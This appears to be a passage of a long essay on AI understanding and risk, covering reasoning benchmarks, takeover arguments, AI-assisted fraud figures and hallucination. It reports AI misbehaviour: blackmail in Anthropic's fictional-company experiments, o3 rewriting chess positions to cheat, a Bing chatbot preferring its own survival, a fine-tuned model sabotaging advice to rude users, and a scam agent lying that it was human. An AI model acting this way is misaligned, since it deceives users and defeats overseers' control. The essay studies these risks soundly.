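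Critics tested this by changing what the models had to produce. In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models nearly always solved the 15-disk puzzle when asked to write a short program for it. This result isn't decisive, because the models may have remembered the program from the many textbooks that include it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that some versions of the original river-crossing puzzle had no solution, so failing them was not evidence of poor reasoning. But the same study found that the model still struggled at around eight disks when it worked in stages. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that letting models move one disk at a time and see the result did not prevent the collapse. Bookkeeping therefore explains some of the failure but probably not all of it.

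Gary Marcus, who took the original result as a severe blow to language models, conceded in *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that many people also fail with eight disks. He replied that people invented computers to do such tedious work without mistakes. This is a fair complaint about reliability, but it no longer distinguishes the models from people who understand the puzzle. In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported that a system of language models had solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves. The system handled each move separately and put it to a vote. Voting removes scattered errors for the same reason that it improves chess play.

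### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a verdict on a model can depend on the software around it. The test uses unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that uses features designed by OpenAI. The standard software carries forward only the notes the model saves. OpenAI's features also preserve the reasoning behind its earlier moves and compress long conversations to fit in its context window.

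Memory therefore explains most of the difference. A person who forgot their reasoning after every turn and had only their notes would also do worse, and the human players faced no such handicap. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels when it kept its memory and ran at its highest effort setting. This is strong evidence that it can learn rules it has never seen. ARC Prize still does not call it human-level general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have definite goals, unlike most of life.

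But the lower score also describes a real system, and someone who uses Astra through another company's software may get much worse results than the best score suggests. Software also made a difference in *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write code for working three-dimensional scenes. Without OpenAI's coding tool, Astra's score fell to roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences as the number of connected steps rose to 13. With the tool, its score fell much less. Claude Fable 5.1, also without a coding tool, dropped sharply at around five steps.

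### What "understanding" would have to mean

People on both sides can accept nearly all of this evidence and still disagree, because they mean different things by "understanding". If understanding requires conscious experience or the causal powers of a brain, as Searle's Chinese room suggests, no test result can show that a model has it. Sceptics who take this view can ignore the Erdős proofs, but they also can't cite the rhyming and beam mistakes as evidence, since Searle's room understands nothing even when its answers are perfect.

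*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) more usefully defines understanding something as having a mental model that reflects its structure, and so being robustly competent, beyond the questions on a particular test. People care about understanding partly because it helps them decide whom to trust. A plumber who can explain why a boiler failed can probably also fix one that fails differently.

Current models meet the first part of this definition in some areas. Othello-GPT had a model of the board, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Current models meet the second part unevenly. A model that can prove a new theorem may lose track of a 13-step scene, and a model's correct explanation is less useful for predicting what it will do next than a correct explanation from the plumber would be.

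Such a system is easy to underestimate or overestimate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends separating competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on a given occasion. A child may fail a test because she misread the question, and Opus 5 reported "solved" for a beam that it could tell would collapse. Opus 5 did know something about beams, but that knowledge would not have protected an engineer who relied on its report.

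Current systems can therefore do more than reproduce or average what people have written. The two proofs that Epoch AI verified under a fixed budget are enough to show this, and the experiments on internal representations suggest that the models don't rely on surface resemblance alone. One can still defend the claim that they only imitate as a philosophical thesis about consciousness or meaning, but that thesis can't be used to predict what the systems will do. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that these systems often produce the signs of understanding where they lack it or fail to use it, and the argument about misplaced trust requires only that claim.

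## Whether a system must understand in order to be dangerous

People who fear AI that only imitates intelligence and people who fear superintelligence often talk as if the two dangers belonged to different kinds of machine. On this view, an imitator could mislead people but couldn't set out to take control of anything, because it would have no desire to. Someone who accepts that AI systems often sound as though they understand when they don't may therefore feel reassured about superintelligence.

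Searle openly argued that a system must understand in order to be dangerous when he reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. In a passage quoted in Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), he wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so there was no real danger of their rising up to kill people. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, explains his reasoning: the malicious motive would have to be real, and without consciousness it can't be. But Searle also found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight, and those robots would have no motives either. His argument rules out robots that kill from malice, but leaves open whether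 training could accidentally produce the same behaviour.

### Competence and access

Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" to describe doing something well without knowing what one is doing. He took the idea from Darwin and Turing. A Victorian critic had complained that, on Darwin's theory, a perfect and beautiful machine could arise without anyone knowing how to make it. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) thought that the critic had described the theory correctly, and that Turing had shown something similar about calculation, since a computer can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett told Big Think that people have the order backwards when they treat understanding as the source of skill. He thought understanding results when enough skills accumulate.

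This makes it hard to use Dennett to support the claim that a takeover would need no understanding. If understanding develops from skills, a system skilled enough to take over might well understand what it was doing. His argument shows only that nobody has to build in the understanding first.

Stuart Russell gave a more direct answer in his reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had called AI a tool rather than a threat because he thought malevolent machines were centuries away. MIRI quotes Russell as saying that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he meant an action's expected score on the objective its designer specified. Suppose the result of an action depends on $n$ variables and the objective includes only $k$ of them. A system that optimises hard will often push the other $n-k$ to extreme values,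 because nothing in the objective counts against it. For example, a program that runs a dam to earn as much as possible from electricity might hold back all the water overnight, when prices are low, and release it at six in the evening. If the objective leaves out the river below the dam, the program will empty the river every night and flood it every evening, harming the fish without any malice.

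A small change to Searle's Chinese room illustrates the same point. The man still matches symbols he cannot read, but the slips he passes out are now payment orders, which a machine outside carries out. When a supplier's invoice comes in, the man finds the matching shapes in his rulebook and copies out the shapes printed beside them, and the machine pays the supplier £40,000. Later a notice comes in that the bank will freeze the room's own account on Friday. The rulebook's author compiled it from records of what account holders do, and they usually move their money after such a notice. So the man copies out another row of shapes, and the machine sends the balance to a bank abroad. The transfer avoids the freeze, though the man didn't intend that and doesn't know that anyone threatened one.

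*Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* observes that Searle's innovation was to put the reader inside the system, carrying out the procedure. From there, it seems obvious that nobody understands anything. But if the slips that leave the room make payments, what happens to the account holders outside depends on how good the rules are and how much money the slips can move. Searle can't reply that the payments would go wrong, because his room never makes a mistake.

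A system can be dangerous even when its output is poor. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in forty-five minutes and, as MIRI recounts, cost the firm $440 million, or about $163,000 a second. The code was very effective at placing orders, even though the orders weren't sensible. For accidents of this kind, Marcus seems right that access matters more than intelligence.

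### Playing the part of an agent

Unlike Knight's code, a language model can appear to pursue goals of its own, because so much of its training data describes people who want things. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023, later published in *Nature*) explains how. Before a conversation begins, the developer gives the model a hidden preamble that introduces a helpful assistant, much as a script introduces a character, and the model continues the script. As the conversation grows, it can influence the model more than the preamble does. If the exchange starts to resemble a love triangle, a likely continuation is what a rejected lover would say. If a user threatens the assistant, the model can draw on the many science fiction stories in which machines fight back. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that if it had to choose between his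 survival and its own, it would probably choose its own.

The comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor knows the part in advance. Shanahan and his co-authors illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, and then asks what the object was, it may say a teapot. If it generates that last answer again, it may say a lamp, which fits all its earlier answers equally well, because it never had a particular object in mind. In the same way, they argue, the model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and has no true self behind them.

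A system that only role-plays can still do harm if it can send email or use a bank account, because its actions then have real consequences. Shanahan and colleagues write that a user who sends real money to a real account will take little comfort from learning that the agent was only playing a part. They think a chatbot that role-plays an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a person under serious threat.

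The game does suggest one limit, since a character that the model makes up afresh with each reply seems unlikely to sustain a conspiracy for months. But Shanahan and his co-authors mention in a footnote that the chatbot could write down its chosen object where the user can't see it. Agents already keep notes between steps, and an agent that has written down a plan can resume it later, whether or not anything in the model stayed committed to it in the meantime.

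Their account concerns base models, and they say it is unclear how well it applies after reinforcement learning. They also cite an experiment by Perez and colleagues in which some training on human feedback made models express a desire for self-preservation more often. So further training is not a reliable way to remove the part.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025), a model played an assistant pursuing an objective for a fictional company, whose staff were also invented, and had the means to act in that role. It came across an email revealing that an employee who might get in the way was having an affair with a colleague, and it blackmailed the employee.

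In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, doubt that studies of this kind show much about how AI systems behave elsewhere. They point out that Anthropic admits in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the objective and put the model under strong pressure. The blackmail rate measured under those conditions is a genuine finding, but nobody should use it to predict how often models would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

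Their title refers to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and his co-authors see similar habits in research on AI "scheming" (the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals). They say researchers rely on striking anecdotes, leave out control conditions, don't define in advance what would count as scheming, and describe the results in words such as "pretending" and "willing".

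One of their examples is an experiment in which researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. The models did so, which mainly shows that they follow instructions. In another example, a model told both to finish its task at all costs and to switch itself off may waver between the two. A model told to recommend one dessert, but informed that another is better, may waver in the same way, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. They do accept that OpenAI's o3 often tried to cheat in a study where models played chess against a much stronger program, since it attempted to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as possible cheating, and an unexpected move may just be a bad one.

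Summerfield and colleagues also compare the model to an actor, and draw a more comforting conclusion. When an actor playing a gangster kneecaps a rival on stage, the audience learns nothing about his own desires or how he behaves at home. This is a good argument against inferring from the blackmail that the model is secretly malevolent. It is a weaker argument about danger, because an agent with tools can do real harm while playing a part. They concede that the ability to scheme is a risk even in a system with no tendency to do it, but consider it a lesser risk because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. However, such a model will also do what a fraudster tells it.

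The blackmail scenario cannot establish how often ordinary work would cue a model to play the villain. It also does not show whether a model could acquire that role without anyone prompting it.

### Habits picked up from stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026), from the research group Truthful AI, investigates that second question with better controls. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In most of them, one character asks for advice and a helpful character gives it. In the sabotage stories, the person asking insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

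The researchers then had another model play a user in conversations about subjects such as medicine, cooking and personal finance, in situations that had not come up in the stories. They ran 720 conversations with a polite user and 720 with a rude one for each trained model, and repeated the training four times. These are the shares of conversations in which GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice:

| Further training | Polite user | Rude user |
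|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.3% |
| 6,000 stories, none with sabotage | 0% | 0.9% |
| 6,000 stories, 100 with sabotage | 0% | 16% |

With 2,000 sabotage stories, the rate after an insult was even higher. In one conversation, a user asked about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping. The assistant gave careful advice at first, but after the user became rude, it recommended bypassing the breaker.

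The model was not just repeating phrases. In another experiment, the stories showed only through body language whether helpers liked working on spreadsheets, while their advice stayed polite and correct. The researchers then had a different model, Kimi-K2.6, choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting somebody. It chose the spreadsheet 66 per cent of the time if the helpers had seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, 16 per cent if they had seemed to dislike them, and 43 per cent after neutral stories.

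The assistant also copied some characters more than others. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10 per cent. The researchers swapped the bees and crows to check that neither was easier to learn. When they instructed the assistant to be dismissive, it favoured the dismissive characters' habit instead. Nobody had trained the assistant to think of itself as a graduate of an elite university, but it picked up the habits of helpers with branded cups or clothing from those universities at a rate of 49.6 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent for otherwise identical helpers from less famous universities.

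These results make it hard to separate imitation from misalignment, because the assistant's imitation of people who resembled it led it to behave in a way its developer did not intend. They also complicate the theatrical picture, since discussing bees in response to a prohibition is not typical of any stock character. The assistant seems to pick up single habits while otherwise still behaving like a polite AI, which would make a bad habit harder to notice than a change of character.

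The danger in practice may be much smaller. Developers train models on stories mixed with huge amounts of other text, and in one of the paper's tests, on a base model, the effect weakened substantially when the researchers used a more realistic mixture. Giving bad electrical advice to rude customers is also much less serious than seizing power.

### Would an imitator's plans break down?

One argument holds that an AI that only imitates intelligence can do local harm, even serious harm, but cannot take over. It could blackmail someone with one email or give bad advice in a paragraph. Taking control of something that people are defending would probably take months, and the defenders would keep changing the situation by locking accounts, moving equipment and setting traps. An imitator can produce a plausible next step when its training data contain something similar, but they contain no true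 account of an AI taking control, because no AI has done so. Sooner or later it would meet an obstacle that nobody had written about. Because it would not understand the aim, it could not improvise as a person would, and would only produce something that sounded like improvisation.

As with the Tower of Hanoi, occasional failures add up over a long task. A system that gets past each unfamiliar obstacle 80 per cent of the time would complete a scheme with thirty such obstacles only about once in 800 attempts. But if a thousand copies of the system tried the scheme independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 71 per cent. That figure assumes the defenders learn nothing from the failed attempts, so the risk depends heavily on whether anyone notices them.

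The argument that a system must understand in order to be dangerous gives no reason why a plan should fail because the system behind it isn't conscious. The argument works only if "understanding" means robust competence, and then the question is how far current systems lack that. GPT-6 Astra did well at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but those games didn't test whether it could succeed against people trying to stop it.

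A better test would give agents a task lasting weeks, with an opponent who adapts and obstacles that the researchers invented after the model's training ended. Other agents would face obstacles that people judge equally difficult but that are familiar from published sources. If the agents recover much less often from the new obstacles, and the gap stays about the same as models improve, the argument about broken plans is probably right. If the gap closes, the argument is wrong, whatever one thinks about the models' inner lives. The researchers should run the test with both a harmless story, such as keeping a village library open after its treasurer resigns, and a sinister one, to meet Summerfield and colleagues' demand to measure what a system can do separately from what it tends to do. In some runs, they should also delete the agents' notes halfway through to see whether the agents can continue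 the plan without them.

The argument about broken plans applies only to a system that has to take control from people who resist. A system needs no plan if people have gradually handed it their payments, records and staffing.

### Understanding and access together

Trading gives an example of every combination. The bottom row of this table uses human traders because hardly anyone disputes that people understand what they are doing.

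| | Narrow access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not understand** | A trading program running on a simulator with play money | Knight Capital's faulty code, trading with the firm's own money |
| **Understands** | A trader who needs a colleague's signature for every order | A trader who has the passwords to approve his own orders |

Wide access makes a large loss possible whether or not the system understands what it is doing. Understanding matters more once someone investigates. Knight's code did nothing to hide its trades, whereas the trader with the passwords can forge a record, blame a colleague, or wait until the auditors leave. A language model that had learned from accounts of rogue traders could try the same things, and they might work until an auditor asked a question that no rogue trader had ever had to answer.

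## How much harm impersonation and fraud do now

A fraudster has to find people with money, approach them believably, hold their interest and get them to pay. Generative models make most of these steps cheaper and some more convincing.

### What changes for the fraudster

Fraudsters usually make first contact by phishing, which means posing as a trustworthy sender in a message to get a click, a password or a payment. Ordinary phishing sends everyone the same text, while spear phishing targets one person with real details of their life, which somebody has to look up. An AI agent can now search the web for a target's job, projects and colleagues, and a language model can turn the results into a message in almost any language. The model can also word every message differently, so filters that look for known scam texts have nothing to match. If the target wants to hear a voice or see a face,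 other generative models can produce a deepfake, which is sound or video that passes as a recording of a real person. If persuasion takes weeks, a language model can keep up many conversations at once.

The fall in the cost of personalized phishing may matter more than any gain in its quality. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) timed themselves researching four targets and writing to each by hand. It took about 34 minutes per target, while their software did the same work for about four cents. Suppose one target in a thousand loses $500, so that each message earns an average of 50 cents. Half an hour of a person's time costs more than that almost anywhere, so only the automated message would be profitable. Fraudsters used to reserve personalized messages for company directors, but at four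 cents each, anyone with a few hundred dollars is worth targeting. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) had already estimated that, for an attacker with a language model, a fully automated personalized attack costs $0.34 and an ordinary one $0.25.

### Whether people can tell

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's game with 126 students and 158 people from an online recruitment site. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. In 1,023 games, these were the shares in which the interrogator chose the machine:

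| System | Told to play a character | Not told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% |

GPT-4.5 was given a page of instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Interrogators then correctly told it from a human only 27 per cent of the time, far below the 70 per cent in Turing's prediction. Fluency alone was not enough to pass, since without the character GPT-4.5 usually failed to convince interrogators it was human, and GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA.

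Most interrogators made small talk or asked about feelings. The most accurate ones said something bizarre or ordered the other party to ignore its instructions. Few people would do either to a friendly stranger or a colleague, and the interrogators had the advantage of knowing that one of the two parties they were talking to was a machine.

People also find it hard to recognise cloned voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites tests from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), in which listeners took a clone for the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, listeners were right about 60 per cent of the time, not far above guessing. One author of the 2024 paper co-founded a company that develops ways to detect AI-made content, so he has a commercial interest in people being bad at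 this, but other researchers have found much the same.

In the largest such study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game with fakes from 138 voice systems. Players recognised 71 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as in a similar study in 2021, but only 61 per cent of those from commercial services. They accepted 64 per cent of real recordings as real, down from 73 per cent in 2021. Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more suspicious of all recorded speech. They may be right, but some of the real clips came from collections that did not exist in 2021, which could explain part of the fall.

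Suspicion this inaccurate is nearly useless as a defence. If one call in a thousand used a cloned voice, a listener with these error rates would doubt about 360 of the thousand callers, and at most one of those 360 would be a fake.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

Heiding and his colleagues also tested their software on 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, whom they divided into four groups. Of those sent ordinary spam, 12 per cent clicked a link. The rate was 54 per cent both for an email written by human experts and for fully automated emails, and 56 per cent for automated emails that a person had checked.

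These numbers come from groups of about 25 people, so the true click rate for the automated emails could easily be 35 or 70 per cent. The volunteers had told the researchers their field of work and expected targeted marketing emails, so they were probably readier to click than most people. The experts sent their whole group the same invitation, and it did as well as the individually tailored ones, perhaps because nearly everyone at a university is interested in a research post.

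Larger trials support the main result. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes simulated attacks on roughly 9,000 university employees, in which AI-written emails did at least as well as those written by professional communications staff. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) used software to collect personal information about 7,700 people, starting with only their email addresses. The trade blog Phishing Tackle reports that the personalised messages got nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three cents each.

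The one trial that concentrated on older people found much lower click rates than Heiding's first trial. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Twelve people (11 per cent) clicked, fewer than one for every twenty emails sent. The trial shows that such messages can work on older people, but it doesn't show that AI made them work better, because no group received human-written emails.

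People who click a link also don't necessarily lose anything, since they may still close the page when it asks for a password. The trials show that AI can match skilled human writers at getting a fraud started, at almost no cost.

### Models as scammers over a week

Romance-baiting scams depend much less on the first message. The scammers befriend somebody online, spend weeks gaining their trust, and then steer them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Organised gangs run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, using trafficked workers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them survivors of trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish their style and draft replies. In one division of about 300 people, 87 per cent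 of the staff only made contact and built trust, the work a language model could most easily take over.

To find out how well a model would do that job, the researchers had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp every day for a week with two new acquaintances. One was an AI agent, but the volunteers believed both were people. On the seventh day, each acquaintance asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46 per cent of the volunteers (about ten) and the person persuaded 18 per cent (about four). Volunteers also reported more trust in the agent and sent it at least 70 per cent of their messages. One volunteer asked the agent whether it was using AI to write its replies, and believed it when it answered that it was typing between work projects.

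The human partners had six hours of training, whereas a real scammer may have months of practice and work under threat of violence. The people also recommended a puzzle game, while the agent recommended a productivity tool, which some volunteers may have found more useful. Installing a free app is a small favour compared with handing over one's savings. So the trial is decent evidence that a model can win people's trust over a week, but much weaker evidence that it would steal more than an experienced criminal.

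The gangs have not replaced their workers with AI. Insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model, and that senior staff always handled the final stage, when the victim pays. None reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish.

### The Arup case

The best-known deepfake theft, which Müller and Choong mention, cost the British engineering firm Arup about $25 million in early 2024. CNN and other news organisations reported that a finance worker in the Hong Kong office received a message, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The worker suspected phishing, but then joined a video call on which everyone else was fake, though they looked and sounded like the financial officer and several other colleagues. The worker made fifteen transfers and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

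The worker was suspicious for the right reason until the deepfakes removed that suspicion. Standard advice at the time was to distrust an odd email until you had seen or heard the sender, which helped the thieves. But they still needed an employee to transfer the money, and a call to the financial officer's usual number before the first transfer would have exposed the fraud.

### The FBI's figures

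The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and includes a section on AI for the first time. The mean losses below, and the rows that exclude investment fraud, are calculated from the report's totals.

| | Complaints | Losses | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | $20,700 |
| AI-linked | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |
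| All investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.649 billion | $118,500 |
| AI-linked investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,100 |
| Everything else | 935,613 | $12.228 billion | $13,100 |
| Everything else, AI-linked | 18,008 | $261 million | $14,500 |

AI-linked complaints make up 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of the losses. Their mean loss is nearly twice the overall figure, which might suggest that AI makes a fraud twice as lucrative. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud takes far more from each victim than other kinds, and it accounts for 71 per cent of the AI-linked money. Outside investment fraud, the AI-linked mean is only about a tenth higher than the general one. (The bureau's breakdown by crime leaves out about 8,900 of the AI-linked complaints, but the comparison comes out much the same without them.)

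Cloned voices account for very little of this money. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, about 0.6 per cent of the AI-linked total. AI-linked impersonation of bosses and suppliers by email cost businesses about $30 million. A single theft as large as Arup's would have nearly doubled that, so one case could change next year's figure a great deal.

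The total is probably too low, because a complaint counts as AI-linked only if it mentions AI, and most victims have no way of knowing whether AI was used. The FBI itself says this about investment fraud. It also reports $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment scams, and says that most are run by gangs in Southeast Asia using forced labour. If the workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed are typical, AI now plays some part in nearly all of those scams, and the true figure for AI-linked losses would be several billion dollars. Other errors inflate the total. Someone who loses their savings to a website advertising an AI trading program may well mention AI in their complaint, even if the scammers didn't use it.

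### What AI added

Even a perfect count of frauds that involved AI would not show how much harm AI had caused, because many of them would have happened anyway. If AI plays a part in a share $s$ of the losses $L$, and those frauds take $m$ times as much as they would have taken without it, the added loss is

$$\Delta = L\,s\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

If all of the $7.2 billion in cryptocurrency investment scams involved AI, and AI raised the scammers' takings by a tenth, it added about $650 million. If it tripled them, it added $4.8 billion. Nobody has measured this multiplier, $m$, for money. The trials suggest that it depends on whom the AI replaces, since personalised messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones, but automated emails did no better than an expert's. A gang that already employs hundreds of experienced scammers may mainly gain speed and the ability to work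 in more languages, while a lone amateur may gain a great deal.

There is no obvious jump in total losses either. Reported losses in the United States rose by 49 per cent in 2022, nearly all of it before ChatGPT came out that November, and by 21, 33 and 26 per cent in the next three years. In Britain, the banking trade body UK Finance counted about £1.17 billion stolen through payment fraud in 2024, roughly the same as in 2023. The British figure does not separate out AI, and the two countries count different things. Still, British losses would probably have risen if AI had transformed fraud by then, although better defences and unreported losses could have hidden some of the effect.

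AI plausibly added between tens of millions and a few billion dollars to American fraud losses in 2025. This harm is serious and already happening, but it does not yet confirm Dennett's fear that counterfeit people would destroy public trust. The listeners who rejected a third of real voices are a small piece of evidence for that fear.

### Which defences work

Software can catch much phishing. In the 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails. It raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 18 genuine emails, so its false alarm rate could plausibly be one in ten. At that rate, an office that receives a thousand genuine emails a day would have about a hundred of them flagged, which would be unworkable.

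Voice detectors have the same problem. The one Müller and Choong used was right 94.5 per cent of the time. If it is equally accurate on real and fake speech, and one call in a thousand is a clone, it would wrongly flag about 55 real callers for every cloned call. Müller and Choong also warn that such detectors often fail on speech from voice systems they were not trained on.

Software is worst at detecting slow scams. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three companies' content filters. None of the filters detected any of the scams, and the few messages they flagged were harmless. The scammer spends most of the week being kind, so there is little to detect. Asking the AI to identify itself didn't work either. When the researchers told three leading models of the time to play a human character and then asked each one 100 times whether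 it was an AI, none of the answers disclosed that it was.

Training people helps a little. Players of the listening game improved from 67 to 71 per cent with practice and then stopped improving. BIFOLD (2026), the Berlin institute where some of Czybik's team work, recommends that staff training include personalised attacks, and that organisations assume some accounts will be compromised and limit what an intruder can do with them.

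The second recommendation is more promising, because a check on the payment works however convincing the message was. One of the twelve people who clicked in the Californian trial, a retired physician of 85, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had refused the transaction. In Operation Level Up, the FBI identifies people who are being drawn into cryptocurrency investment scams and warns them. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026) reports that the operation has notified more than 8,000 people since 2024 and reduced losses by more than $500 million. That is the FBI's own estimate of what people would otherwise have lost. It comes to about $62,000 each, very close to the average loss in a cryptocurrency complaint, and is plausible if most of them would have kept paying. But victims may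 not believe the warning, because it comes from a stranger claiming to be from the FBI, after they have befriended the scammer. In April 2025 the FBI had to warn the public about scammers impersonating its own complaint centre.

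## How much harm errors and misplaced trust do now

Voice-cloning fraud is deliberate, but a language model can also mislead people when nobody intends it to, by presenting a false statement as fact. Engineers call this a hallucination, and it does harm when someone believes the statement and acts on it.

### Why language models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

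The four researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace such errors to both main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns which texts are likely. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has seen enough text rarely misspells a word. But it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, because birthdays follow no pattern. Biographers and obituary writers state birthdays confidently, and a model that has learned to write like them does the same.

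Kalai and his co-authors estimate how often this will happen using Turing's method for judging how much a sample has missed. A birdwatcher who has seen most of the species on her list only once can be fairly sure she has missed many others. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if every document it learned from was accurate.

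These errors are avoidable. A program that looked up answers in a list, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never invent a birthday. It would be bad at predicting text, though, so pre-training doesn't produce such a program. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers mostly judge their models by tests that reward guessing.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points if it answers and none if it doesn't, so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance is worth making. Now suppose the test subtracts $k$ points for a wrong answer:

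$$\text{expected score}=p-(1-p)\,k$$

This is more than zero only if $p>k/(1+k)$. Someone who wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold $t$ can therefore set $k/(1+k)=t$, which gives

$$k=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. A model that is 60 per cent sure expects −0.6 and should admit that it doesn't know. (Kalai and his co-authors print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that is a slip, since a penalty of 2 goes with a threshold of two thirds.)

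Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The choice of scoring can reverse a comparison between models. When OpenAI announced the paper, it published results for two of its own models on short factual questions. The last column below applies the penalty of 3 to those results, per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Usual score | Score with penalty |
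|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −56 |

On the usual scoring, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The derivation proves that guessing is the best strategy under the usual scoring, but not how much of the hallucination in finished models comes from the tests. Developers who reward checkable results in training often use the same all-or-nothing scoring, which would encourage guessing directly. Customers may also prefer an assistant that always gives an answer. If so, better tests would help less than Kalai and his co-authors hope.

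### How often current models are wrong

A model's error rate depends so much on the question that no single figure describes it. The best evidence on how error rates have changed is *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which repeated 50 published tests of language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. A 2023 study had found that 55 per cent of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same requests to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a citation.

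Of the 50 original findings, 22 had largely disappeared by September 2026, 17 had weakened, 8 held and 3 had grown stronger. Those that had weakened included hallucinations about specialised subjects and invented names of software packages. The invented names are dangerous because a criminal can publish malicious code under them. The analysis is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, as UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* points out, but its results agree with Yang and Wang's engineering test, in which the newest models mostly avoided an older model's mistake.

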